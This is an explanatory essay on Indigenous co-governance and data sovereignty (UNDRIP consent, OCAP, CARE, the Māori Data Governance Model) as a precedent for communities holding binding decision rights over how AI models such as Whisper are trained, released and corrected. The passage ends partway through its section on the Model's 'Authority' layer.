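# Indigenous co-governance as a precedent for shared decision rights over AI systems

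## What a binding say is, and why Indigenous arrangements are a test of it

Indigenous co-governance is the sharing of authority over policy and major decisions between an Indigenous people and a government. Most arrangements concern land, rivers and fisheries, but Indigenous organisations have more recently claimed the same kind of authority over data about their peoples. These arrangements are relevant to AI because they are existing attempts to give a community a decision right, which is a recognised power to decide a matter, alone or jointly, rather than just to hear about it or comment on it. It is an open question whether a community could hold such a right over how a developer trains, releases and corrects an AI model.

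### A speech model and 1,381 hours of Māori

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes recorded speech and can translate it into English. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they built it from 680,000 hours of audio found on the internet with transcripts. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English. Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, accounted for 1,381 hours, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

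Radford and colleagues filtered this material for quality. They removed transcripts that other software had produced, checked that the spoken language matched the written one, and inspected the worst sources by hand. Their account of the data processing includes no step for asking speakers, broadcasters or Māori institutions for permission. OpenAI then published the model for anyone to download.

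Papa Reo, a Māori language-technology project, objected to OpenAI's Whisper. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked where projects like Whisper got their Indigenous data and who had given them access to it. They also asked who gave developers the right to make a derived work from the data and release it openly (quoted in Willison 2023). Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, told Context that generative AI could help to revive Indigenous languages, but said, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, which it could do because it held the recordings. Nobody had the same power over Māori speech that was already on the web.

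*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a collection of data can be fully open and still violate a people's collective authority. It is therefore not enough to reply that the audio was already public. Someone who uploads a recording may be content for others to hear it, but that doesn't mean they could license the language on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

The case involves three separate powers: to refuse the use, to set conditions on it, and to demand a correction afterwards. Correction was an issue from the start. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper's translation of speech into English, scoring its overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The largest version scored 32.2 for French and 10.2 for Māori.

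The grievance extends well beyond New Zealand. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said in a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva (*EMRIP19*, 2026) that others were already scraping and compiling Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces without consent. The chair of the meeting's AI panel listed exclusion from decision-making among the concerns, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Peoples and stakeholders

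A company that wants outside opinions usually speaks of stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in what it does, and it decides how much weight to give each interest. Indigenous peoples, by contrast, governed themselves before the present states existed, and they hold that their authority to do so continues.

Treaties are the best evidence for that claim, since governments sign them with other polities, not interest groups. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, cites Treaty No. 6, which the Cree and other nations made with the British Crown in 1876, and the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin, or Sioux. Both have clauses on consent. New Zealand's founding agreement is the Treaty (Te Tiriti o Waitangi), which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840 and whose Māori and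 English texts differ. *Mana Raraunga*, by the Royal Society Te Apārangi, the country's academy of sciences and humanities, holds that the Treaty guarantees Māori rights to data that relates to Māori.

The UN General Assembly put the general claim into words in September 2007, when 143 states voted for the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It is not a treaty and does not bind states as one would, although Canada endorsed it without qualification in 2016. The text, in Department of Justice Canada's edition of *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020), begins from self-determination: the right of a people to settle its own political status and development. Four articles matter most for a say over AI:

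- Article 18: Indigenous peoples have the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures.
- Article 19: states must consult and cooperate with them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
- Article 31: they have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and the intellectual property in them.
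- Article 32: states must consult them to obtain consent before approving any project that affects their "lands or territories and other resources", and must provide redress for such projects.

Recordings of oral tradition clearly fall under Article 31. A training run falls under Article 32 only if data counts as a resource. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru thinks it does, and told Context that "data is like our land and natural resources", but the drafters left no guidance on this. The larger difficulty is that the duties fall on states, and OpenAI is a company. The most a Māori claimant could argue from Article 31 is that the New Zealand government should take effective measures to protect the right. The Expert Mechanism addressed consent over data, and the effects of AI, in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025).

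### Consent and the argument over a veto

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a people gives through its own institutions, without pressure, before the act and with full information. The Expert Mechanism defines each term. "Free" means there is no intimidation or manipulation, and the people choose their own representatives. "Prior" means they are involved while the design is still open, with time to deliberate. "Informed" means they get accurate information in a language they understand, including how reversible the project is. Consent is also a collective right, which no individual member can exercise for the rest. By that standard, a speaker who accepts a video site's terms of service has not given a people's consent.

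The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether a people can stop a project by withholding consent. Under Article 10, no relocation "shall take place without" consent, and Article 29 is nearly as strict about hazardous waste. Articles 19 and 32 are softer. They require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which a government can read as a duty to try to obtain it. Article 46 also permits limits on the Declaration's rights if they are set by law and strictly necessary to protect the rights of others or meet compelling needs of a democratic society.

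The Expert Mechanism answers that arguing about a "veto" detracts from the idea of consent. That is a little evasive, since a community facing a mine needs to know whether the mine will go ahead. Elsewhere in the same study, the Mechanism more definitely endorses a sliding scale on which consent becomes mandatory once a measure is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or lands. A state that proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and exposes itself to review by courts, where it carries the burden of proof.

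The Supreme Court of Canada set out what a government must prove in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), a case about land to which a First Nation held title. According to the Expert Mechanism's summary, the government must have met its duty to consult and must be pursuing a compelling and substantial objective. Its action must also be necessary and proportionate, and must not deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. The Expert Mechanism also quotes James Anaya, a legal scholar and former UN special rapporteur, who says that a merely commercial purpose is not a valid public objective. If courts applied that principle to AI, it would count heavily against a developer whose only reason for overriding a refusal was to make a better product.

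Consent in this sense is weaker than a veto, because a court can allow a project to proceed without it, but much stronger than consultation, because the other side has to justify going ahead. Taking part also carries a risk. In a Norwegian case that the Expert Mechanism discusses, the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, even though the Parliament had not consented. The experts worried that such rulings would discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all.

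### From hearing about a decision to making it

Consent sits partway along a range. *New Zealand Natural Resource Governance* describes ways of managing a shared resource that run from information and consultation to joint decision-making and delegated power. The range below adds consent and sole control, and shows what a refusal achieves at each step.

| Position of the people | What the other party must do | Effect of a refusal |
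|---|---|---|
| Informed | Tell them what it has decided | None |
| Consulted | Hear their views before it decides | It may go ahead regardless |
| Asked for consent | Negotiate with agreement as the aim | It must justify going ahead, if necessary in court |
| Joint decision | Decide together with them | The matter stops, or goes to a deadlock rule |
| Sole control | Accept their decision | The refusal is final |

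Self-government, co-governance and co-management are easy to confuse. Self-government means that a people runs its own internal and local affairs through its own institutions. In co-governance, a people and the state share strategic decisions, while in co-management they share day-to-day operations. This follows the distinction between governance and management in *Principles for effectively co-governing natural resources*, a report by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General. A people can therefore co-manage a lake under rules that the government alone has set.

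People use the term "co-governance" more loosely than its definitions suggest. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission, in *Co-governance, Human Rights and te Tiriti o Waitangi*, counts co-management of rivers and mountains as co-governance, along with cases where Māori exercise a form of self-determination "as a delegation of state power". Delegation fits poorly with a people's claim to authority of its own, because whoever delegates a power can usually take it back.

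A board can have equal seats and still lack a binding say. A former minister for Treaty negotiations, writing in the NZ Herald, recalls that nearly all the agreements in question created boards with half their members from iwi (Māori tribes) and half from central and local government, but that official guidelines required local councils to keep the final decision. The former minister adds that councils have not had to override the boards. That record has some practical value, but because the councils keep the final decision, the boards' formal rights are closer to consultation than to joint decision.

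### Authority over data

*Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the inherent rights and responsibilities of Indigenous peoples to control data that derive from them and that pertain to their communities, knowledge, lands and waters. Governments typically use "data sovereignty" to mean that data stored in a country fall under that country's law. Under the Indigenous definition, the rights belong to the people wherever the data are stored.

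The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, listed twelve such rights in 2023. West's summary includes the rights to consent, refuse certain uses, and govern access, as well as a right to collective privacy, which extends to requesting erasure. Two sets of principles, CARE and OCAP, turn the idea into guidance for people who handle data.

The law still gives Indigenous groups only limited control over their data. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 makes no provision for group rights, as the Royal Society Te Apārangi observes, so it can help an individual Māori person but not an iwi. West finds that the country has no enforceable mechanisms for collective data rights and that institutions treat their commitments as optional. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous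 in AI, told Context that this power stops at the reservation's border and that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data.

### Four questions for any arrangement

A people may get far more power from a dull procedural clause than from a grand statement of its authority. Four questions help to determine how much power an arrangement gives.

1. *Who holds the right?* For Māori speech it could be the speaker, the station that kept the tapes, an iwi or a national body. The Expert Mechanism warns that legitimate representatives can be hard to identify where colonisation has undermined a people's institutions, and that dealing with the wrong ones can undermine any consent.
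2. *Which decisions does it cover?* A right over access to recordings may leave out the model that a developer makes from them.
3. *What happens when the parties disagree?* The answer is the deadlock rule. It might be a casting vote, an arbitrator, a court or a minister, and if there is no rule, the party that controls the resource will usually get its way.
4. *What remedy follows if someone ignores the right?* Under Article 11 of the Declaration, states must provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. Giving back a carving is a well-understood act. Giving back what a model has learned is much less so.

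### Where in a model's life a say could bind

Training comes first. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion of them. During training, software gives the model examples, in this case 30-second audio clips with their transcripts, and adjusts the numbers to bring its predictions closer to the right answer. What the model learns is stored in the weights, so it would still work if the developer deleted every recording afterwards. A people's refusal is therefore most effective before training begins, when there is nothing to undo. They could also agree to training with conditions, such as leaving out sacred material or limiting what the model is used for.

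Deployment is when the developer puts the model to use. The developer may run the model on its own computers and let customers send requests, in which case it can still restrict uses or switch the service off. Or it may publish the weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper, and then it cannot recall the copies. Permission to train gives no say over this stage. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by London's Serpentine gallery for which 15 British choirs made recordings. The choirs consented to training, but they do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition. The choirs are not an Indigenous people, but an iwi that agreed only to training would be in the same position.

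Once someone finds a fault, correction can mean repairing the model's output, removing the influence of particular data, or withdrawing the model. Developers do this routinely when they see a reason to. Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper was making up speakers' names, and fixed this by training it a little further on transcripts that did not label the speakers. Communities lack a way to oblige a developer to act. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), the Algonquian Dictionaries Project once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deleting a file from a repository does not change a model already trained on it, and as Perry and colleagues put it, "a model does not forget on request". Researchers are working on machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model.

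The UN standard for consent arguably covers all three points. The Expert Mechanism holds that consent must be ongoing, and that a general agreement that omits later phases of a project does not count. Miole and Park (2026) draw the same conclusion for AI in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, an opinion piece for the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*. They propose requiring consent at design, deployment, evaluation and revision, and including Indigenous people as decision-makers on the bodies that set standards and audit systems. They do not specify what would happen if a developer and an Indigenous people disagreed.

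Evidence on how a binding say works comes from governing documents and statutes, case reports, audits, technical experiments on trained models, and the record of governments that later took shared authority away. Few of the people who designed these arrangements had AI in mind, so most lessons from them apply to AI only by analogy.

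## What CARE and OCAP grant on paper

OCAP and CARE are short lists of principles for handling data about Indigenous peoples. OCAP is older and belongs to First Nations, the Indigenous peoples in Canada who are neither Inuit nor Métis. CARE dates from 2018 and 2019 and applies to Indigenous peoples everywhere. A people could cite either one to try to stop a developer from training on its data, but neither is a law, so whether the developer has to comply depends on who holds the data and what other rules apply.

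### The four OCAP principles

OCAP came out of a health survey. In the late 1990s a national steering committee of First Nations representatives was preparing to survey health in their own communities, and it needed rules for the information that people would hand over. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC), the independent non-profit that now looks after OCAP, traces its work back to that committee. The letters stand for four principles:

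- *Ownership*: a First Nation owns its cultural knowledge and information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
- *Control*: First Nations and the bodies that represent them have a right to seek control over every stage of research and data management that affects them.
- *Access*: First Nations can get data about themselves wherever the data sit, and they decide who else may see them.
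- *Possession*: First Nations, or a steward they have chosen, physically hold the data.

Possession was added later, and it makes the other three principles enforceable. When a university keeps the only copy of a survey, the First Nation may own the answers in principle. But if the university passes them to a software company, the First Nation has to find out, object, and then look for a court or a funder willing to act. If the First Nation keeps the records on its own server, the university has to ask for them. Te Hiku Media held its own data when it turned companies away.

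However, possession does nothing about data that somebody else collected, such as census returns or hospital files, or about copies already shared. The committee had questionnaires in mind, so the principles don't explicitly cover trained models. Applied to AI, possession would reasonably mean holding a model's weights as well as the records.

### The organisation behind OCAP

FNIGC got its mandate in 2009 from the First Nations-in-Assembly, the chiefs or their proxies who meet through the Assembly of First Nations (AFN). They asked it to promote, protect and advance OCAP and First Nations' jurisdiction over research and information management, according to the AFN's *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025). OCAP therefore has the backing of elected leaders, which is unusual for a set of data principles.

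OCAP is also a registered trademark, so its owner can object when someone uses the name misleadingly, for instance to sell a data service as OCAP-compliant when it isn't. The trademark gives the owner no power over a company that trains AI on First Nations data and never mentions OCAP.

FNIGC's online course on the OCAP principles has passed 10,000 learners, and FNIGC takes requests from people who want to use its data. The magazine Policy Options describes OCAP as widely cited in health and demographic research. But a researcher can take the course, cite the principles and still keep the data, so compliance by researchers and agencies has to be checked through audits and case records.

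The authority belongs to each First Nation, not to FNIGC. *Beneath the cloud, the land* (Hogan-Stacey, 2026) quotes FNIGC's definition of sovereignty, which includes a First Nation's right to self-government and "freedom from interference in internal affairs". This is a demanding standard for a small community, which may have no statistician and nowhere secure to keep records.

The chiefs' solution is a network of regional information governance centres that First Nations would govern and that would provide data and statistical services to every First Nation. In 2016, the chiefs called on Canada to fund the work. FNIGC and its regional partners sent the federal government a full plan, the First Nations Data Governance Strategy, in March 2020, and the 2021 federal budget committed money for a first phase. That phase began with ten regional teams, whose job was to ask First Nations what form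 their centre should take and which services they needed most. A national team at FNIGC coordinated them.

In June 2023, Canada promised "sufficient sustainable support" for Indigenous data sovereignty in its action plan for implementing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The federal money ran out on 31 March 2025, and in November 2025 the Assembly of First Nations was still asking for a second phase, which would pay for demonstration projects and speed up the opening of fully working centres. It reports that work is progressing in every region, at a pace that regional leaders set.

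Possession should free First Nations from depending on whoever holds their data, but under this plan they depend on the federal government to pay for the institutions that would hold and manage it. A government could therefore weaken OCAP as a decision right by letting a grant expire, without disputing any of the four principles.

### How CARE came about

CARE began at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes how Indigenous and allied academics and practitioners compared nine existing frameworks, including OCAP, the principles of the Māori and Australian data sovereignty networks, and several mainstream codes for open data. The participants drafted their own principles in small groups, then sent the draft to Indigenous leaders, scholars and data networks for comment. Unlike OCAP,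 which has a mandate from chiefs, CARE therefore rests on expertise and wide consultation.

CARE responds in particular to FAIR, a 2016 set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, and therefore easier to train AI systems on. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which hosts the CARE principles, objects in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that FAIR and similar codes ignore "power differentials and historical contexts".

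The workshop nevertheless kept FAIR and added to it. FAIR would deal with the properties of the data, and CARE with the people involved and the purposes the data serve. Carroll and colleagues want institutions to follow both sets, but the two can conflict. An unrestricted collection of oral histories is more reusable than one where elders vet every request. Carroll and colleagues want data shared "on Indigenous terms", but they give no rule for which principles take precedence when a funder demands open data and an Indigenous people refuses.

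CARE has four principles, each with three parts:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems that let Indigenous nations and communities use and reuse data; that support policy decisions and the evaluation of services; and that reflect community values |
| Authority to control | Recognition of Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in their data; access to the data they need in order to govern; and the power to set the protocols for governing data |
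| Responsibility | Respectful relationships with the peoples the data come from; investment in their skills and data capabilities; and data grounded in their languages and cultures |
| Ethics | Less harm and more benefit, as Indigenous peoples judge them; justice, with Indigenous representation and participation; and care over future uses |

Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data broadly, to include information about lands, resources and the environment; information about Indigenous persons, such as health and census records; and information about peoples as collectives, such as oral histories and clan knowledge. The data can come from an Indigenous people or a government. The Māori speech in Whisper's training data would probably qualify, at least where the recordings contain stories or traditional knowledge.

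Carroll and colleagues want data producers, stewards, publishers and other users of Indigenous data to act on CARE in research, government and institutional settings. They mention machine learning as one of the movements in tension with Indigenous rights in data, but they don't set out any duties specific to AI developers.

### The limits of "authority to control"

CARE's "authority to control" is weaker than the decision right its name suggests when another organisation holds the data. Indigenous peoples must still be the ones to determine the protocols for data governance, but in decisions about such data the wording is only that they should be "actively involved in stewardship decisions". Carroll and colleagues observe that non-Indigenous governments, institutions and agencies hold most Indigenous data. For most of the data, then, CARE provides for involvement in particular decisions,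 which could mean anything from a place on an advisory panel to a joint decision.

CARE can also be read more generously, as letting a people set the protocol while the holder only applies it with the people's help. The protocol could then prohibit training outright, leaving the holder no discretion. That would be a strong right, but CARE has no body that could adopt such a protocol on a people's behalf, no rule for resolving a deadlock if the holder rejects it, and no penalty or compensation if the holder goes ahead with training.

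CARE is more helpful on who holds the right. Carroll and colleagues treat Indigenous peoples and their nations as the rights-holders, as distinct from Indigenous health services, non-profits and businesses, which have no inherent sovereignty. A developer with a letter of support from an Indigenous clinic therefore may not have obtained anything from the nation whose members the clinic treats. Likewise, FNIGC can speak for First Nations only as far as they authorise it to.

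CARE doesn't specify a court or a voting rule, partly because it is a list of principles for peoples in more than 90 countries. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for further research on what mechanisms would support CARE and how it could apply to existing databases. The second question is especially relevant to AI, since developers have already collected much of their training data.

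Their examples of early adopters also show how much remained to be done in 2020. The Smithsonian Institution had just issued a directive on its digital collections, with a category for sensitive material such as items private to a clan. Carroll and colleagues describe the directive as an opportunity to explore bringing CARE into the institution's open-access policy, which had not yet happened. They also compared CARE with the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for government data. Of CARE's four principles, the Charter directly addressed only collective benefit, and its principle of "open by default" had no counterpart in CARE.

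### A request to train on survey records

Suppose a company asks for the health survey records of forty First Nations to train a model that predicts who will develop diabetes. The answers to the four questions about any decision right are as follows.

| Question | OCAP | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right? | Each First Nation, which may act through a representative body | The Indigenous peoples concerned, with no particular body to act for them |
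| Does it cover training? | Probably, since control extends to every stage of data management; nothing specific on the finished model | Probably, since governance extends to use and reuse; nothing specific on the finished model |
| What happens if the parties disagree? | No deadlock rule, but First Nations that possess the records can refuse | No deadlock rule |
| What remedy follows a breach? | None in the principles | None in the principles |

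If a First Nations centre holds the only copy of the data, it can deny the company access or bargain over terms. The centre might offer to train the model on its own computers, keep the weights, and let the company send queries. A contract with those terms would give the First Nations something a court can enforce. CARE would be useful in the negotiation as a list of questions: whether the First Nations themselves could use the model, whether the company would train local staff, and who would judge the risk of harm.

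The position is different if a provincial health department has a copy. Under OCAP the First Nations own the information, and under CARE they should be involved in the decision. But the department can hand over the records unless privacy law, an agreement or its own policy stops it. Privacy law may not help much, because even if the department removed names and addresses, the model might still lead an insurer to treat a whole community as a bad risk.

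Neither set of principles settles what should happen if thirty-nine First Nations agree and one refuses. The centre could leave that nation's records out of the training data, but records from neighbouring communities with similar health problems might still reveal a good deal about it. The First Nations would have to agree on a rule for this among themselves, preferably before the company's request arrived.

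In *Canada’s Pursuit of Digital Sovereignty and Its Implications for First Nations*, written for the Ontario Bar Association, Farah (2026) is more optimistic about OCAP, arguing that the principles are more than aspirational and that law and policy increasingly recognise them. Farah points to First Nations' work on a network of their own data centres, and to a First Nations Data Table that the Chiefs of Ontario have started with the provincial government. Both could give First Nations more possession of their data and more bargaining power, but neither imposes obligations on companies.

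Farah makes a stronger argument from the duty to consult, which comes from section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982. The Crown must consult First Nations when it is considering an action that could harm their rights, and Farah argues that this includes government plans for data centres on or near their traditional territories. The duty does not cover a private company's choice of training data, because that is not an action of the Crown. If a government department decided to give the company survey records, that would be a Crown action, but a court would also have to accept that control over data is one of the rights that section 35 protects. Even then, the Crown would have to consult the First Nations and, where appropriate, accommodate their concerns, but it would not have to accept a refusal.

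### What First Nations chiefs have asked for on AI

On 3 December 2025, First Nations chiefs passed Resolution 45/2025 by consensus, asking the Canadian government to make rules that would give OCAP legal force over AI. The resolution, the Assembly of First Nations' (AFN) *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that outside researchers have appropriated First Nations knowledge and data for profit, and that the AFN had no representative on the federal government's AI task force. It also notes that Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in February 2025, although the convention does not consider Indigenous peoples' rights.

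The chiefs want the AFN to give the government a policy that First Nations have developed, with "strict regulations" in line with OCAP. The regulations would require transparency about how developers create and operate AI systems, and guarantee First Nations compensation for the use of their data and knowledge. The chiefs also directed an AFN committee to develop a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026. They asked for dedicated funding for First Nations-led language technology.

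Two other clauses address decision rights more directly. In one, the chiefs affirm that First Nations will control which of their data they share, how the data are governed, and "who may access data products". A trained model is arguably a data product, so this goes further than the wording of OCAP or CARE. In the other, they call on the government to obtain free, prior and informed consent from affected First Nations when it expands its use of AI in public services. They mention health benefits and Jordan's Principle, under which First Nations children should get the services they need without waiting for governments to settle who pays. The consent clause does not cover private developers.

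The chiefs can direct the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) but can only call on Canada to act. The AFN's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes the AFN as an advocacy organisation that takes its mandates from these resolutions. A resolution is good evidence of what First Nations leaders want and obliges the AFN to pursue those aims, but it creates no duties for a developer.

Draft resolution 51 in the Assembly of First Nations' *July 2026 Annual General Assembly Revised On-Time Draft Resolutions* (2026) would direct the AFN to call for "strict, binding regulatory frameworks" developed jointly by Canada and First Nations. These frameworks would require all AI developers and cloud providers to uphold OCAP and respect First Nations' jurisdiction over their data and cultural knowledge. The AFN would also publicly oppose expanding AI data centres onto Treaty lands without First Nations' consent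 or invitation. The draft leaves the choice of regulator, the penalties and any deadlock rule for later negotiation.

Draft 51 also criticises the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that lapsed in January 2025. It says the government pursued the bill without adequate "nation-to-nation consultation", and that the result was seriously deficient in recognising collective Indigenous rights and OCAP. The draft does not describe what consultation did take place. If the criticism is right, the government fell short of Article 19 of the UN Declaration.

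It is unclear whether draft 51 passed. AFN resolutions need 60 per cent support, as Global News reported when chiefs voted down a resolution on infrastructure. The AFN's August bulletin on the July meeting, *AFN Annual General Assembly* (2026), reports that 38 of 58 resolutions passed. It describes several of those that passed, including ones on wildfires and provincial separation, but none on AI.

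A draft resolution that doesn't get a vote at an assembly can also pass later. The Assembly of First Nations' executive committee adopted six resolutions in February 2025 that chiefs had not reached at the December 2024 assembly, according to its *AFN Executive Committee Adopts Resolutions from the December 2024 Special Chiefs Assembly* (2025). Chiefs also proposed a resolution on regional data centres for the September 2025 assembly, and the committee approved it two months after that assembly.

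## What the Māori data governance model and the agreements with the Crown grant

In New Zealand, iwi leaders have negotiated relationship agreements with two government departments that hold data about Māori. One of the agreements led to a detailed model of how the whole public service should govern Māori data. Unlike OCAP and CARE, the agreements are signed by senior officials, but they still leave those officials free to make the final decision.

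### The Mana Ōrite agreements

The Data Iwi Leaders Group, part of a national forum of iwi chairs, is the iwi party to both agreements. It works through a charitable trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga. On 30 October 2019 the group's chairperson, Karen Vercoe, signed a Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement with Liz Macpherson, who then ran Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. The two organisations call it the first of its kind between iwi-Māori and the Crown (the state as a party to the Treaty) in a covering letter to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021).

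The group made a similar agreement with the Department of Internal Affairs on 22 June 2021. Stats NZ and Internal Affairs were the right departments to approach because their heads also held roles that covered other agencies. The head of Stats NZ was the Government Chief Data Steward, who sets the direction for how agencies manage data, and the head of Internal Affairs was the Government Chief Digital Officer, who sets digital policy and standards.

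The central phrase in both agreements is "equal explanatory power". The Department of Internal Affairs' *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) defines this as the parties accepting each other's perspectives, knowledge systems and world-views as equally valid to decisions made under the relationship. Suppose officials want to link genealogical records to other government data, and the iwi leaders object that genealogy is tapu, or restricted under Māori custom. The officials have agreed to give that objection the same standing as a statistician's argument about accuracy. The parties have not agreed on who decides when the two arguments conflict.

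*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) translates the term more strongly, describing Mana Ōrite in its glossary as an agreement "based on equal authority". If the parties had equal authority, neither could act alone on a shared matter. The Internal Affairs agreement contains no provision that strong.

### A vote, a veto or a hearing

The practical clauses of the Internal Affairs agreement are modest. The iwi leaders and the Chief Digital Officer meet twice a year to discuss strategy and share information. They agree on an annual work programme and review the whole agreement every three years. The department "may" provide money, staff or tools but doesn't have to.

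The iwi leaders cannot vote on or veto the department's decisions, and there is no rule for breaking a deadlock. The parties first take disputes to face-to-face discussion under tikanga (Māori custom). If that fails, they have promised only a process that respects the agreement's principles, with no arbitrator or minister to settle the dispute.

The work programme is a partial exception, because both sides have to approve it. The iwi leaders could refuse to include a project on AI standards, but the department could then run it alone, under statutory functions that the iwi leaders acknowledge in the agreement.

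The agreement is a strong form of consultation, with an unusual rule about which reasons count. If the department wanted to recommend an overseas chatbot to every public agency, the iwi leaders could object at one of the two yearly meetings. The chief executive would have to take their reasons seriously, but could still recommend the chatbot.

The agreement also leaves the underlying right with iwi and hapū (subtribes). The parties recognise them as the Crown's partners under the Treaty, and treat their own relationship as one small part of that larger one. Each iwi therefore still deals with ministers directly, and the Data Iwi Leaders Group's approval of a project isn't the same as that iwi's consent.

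An agency that listens to iwi can also end up handing them some of its work. The 2018 census missed more than 30 per cent of the Māori population, and Stats NZ had to fill the gaps from other government records. Technicians from the Data Iwi Leaders Group then worked with Stats NZ statisticians on better estimates of the size of each iwi. For the 2023 census, Stats NZ let iwi collectives run the collection in two areas. According to Kukutai and colleagues, this was the first time it had let iwi lead part of an official statistical exercise. Stats NZ chose to give up that control, and the agreement's definition of equal explanatory power would not have required it to.

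### The Māori Data Governance Model

The most substantial product of the Stats NZ agreement is the Māori Data Governance Model, published in 2023. Work on it began in 2020 with workshops of iwi leaders, Māori data experts and senior officials from 16 agencies. Māori members of a joint working group then designed the Model, while the government members studied what would help or hinder agencies in implementing it. Māori experts decided what the Model would contain, but it was up to the government to implement it.

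Kukutai and colleagues define Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is "about, from or connected to Māori", including data about population, place, culture and environment. A hospital record, a recorded song and a pollution reading from an ancestral river would all qualify. They hold that the data remains Māori data even after someone removes names or ethnic labels. This matters for AI because developers often assume that removing identifying details solves the privacy problem.

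This definition is so wide that almost every large national dataset contains some Māori data. An agency can't tell from the definition alone which uses need permission and from whom. The Model leaves that to a classification system. Kukutai and colleagues add that they want to make the conditions for using the data explicit, not to keep non-Māori from using it.

They base their claim on the Treaty, which requires the Crown to protect taonga, or treasured things, tangible and intangible. How far this duty covers data is less settled than the Model's language suggests. Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge that the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Treaty breaches, did not specify in its 2021 report which data are taonga in their own right. The Tribunal did find that the Crown has a heightened duty to protect Māori rights and interests in the digital domain, because how a country regulates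 that domain can affect the integrity of Māori knowledge.

Five values guide the Model. Agencies should care for data as a taonga, return control of Māori data to iwi and other Māori, answer for their decisions, use data for good, and "decolonise" data systems by dismantling structures that dispossess Māori of their data. Eight pillars turn these into work for agencies. The main demands under each are:

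- *Capacity and workforce*: train Māori data specialists, and stop analyses that blame Māori for poor outcomes or ignore their circumstances.
- *Infrastructure*: decide jointly with Māori on government data systems, including whether to close harmful ones.
- *Collection*: gather only necessary data, with explicit support from at least one Māori collective that has rights in it.
- *Protection*: protect the privacy of groups as well as individuals, and store Māori data in New Zealand where practicable.
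- *Access, sharing and repatriation*: let Māori control how agencies share Māori data, and return data to the people it came from.
- *Use and reuse*: obtain free, prior and informed consent before using or sharing Māori data, including for a new purpose.
- *Quality and system integrity*: apply Māori data standards.
- *Classification*: sort data under a Māori framework, on which the work of the other pillars depends.

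Several of these are decision rights. Joint decisions on infrastructure would give Māori more than the Mana Ōrite agreements do, and the consent rule is stricter than existing law. Under the Privacy Act 2020, an agency generally needs a lawful purpose connected with its work, and collection must be necessary for that purpose. The Act doesn't require consent by default, so an agency could comply with it and still breach the Model.

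Full repatriation in the Model is stricter still, because an agency returns the data, deletes its copies and backups, and asks for temporary access if it needs the data later. First Nations in Canada favour the same approach in their data governance strategy, according to Kukutai and colleagues.

The consent rule has drawbacks that Kukutai and colleagues don't fully confront. Their example is the Equity Index, a formula for funding schools. It uses 27 variables linked to low educational achievement, including contact with the youth justice and prison systems, which the government draws from a research database with names removed. The students never opted in, and the government assumed it had public approval. But the index directs money towards schools with disadvantaged students. If an iwi refused to let the ministry use its members' records, the formula might underestimate what their schools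 need. A collective could reasonably accept that risk to keep control of the data, or decide that the money matters more. Either way, somebody would have to decide on the children's behalf, and the Model would still need a rule for choosing who that is.

### The layer called Authority

Kukutai and colleagues put a layer called Authority above all eight pillars. They warn that without effective powers, the Model "risks being diluted to voluntary guidance", which they say would not achieve what they want. The 2020 workshops had shown that Māori wanted far more than voluntary principles and had "no appetite for yet more advisory committees".

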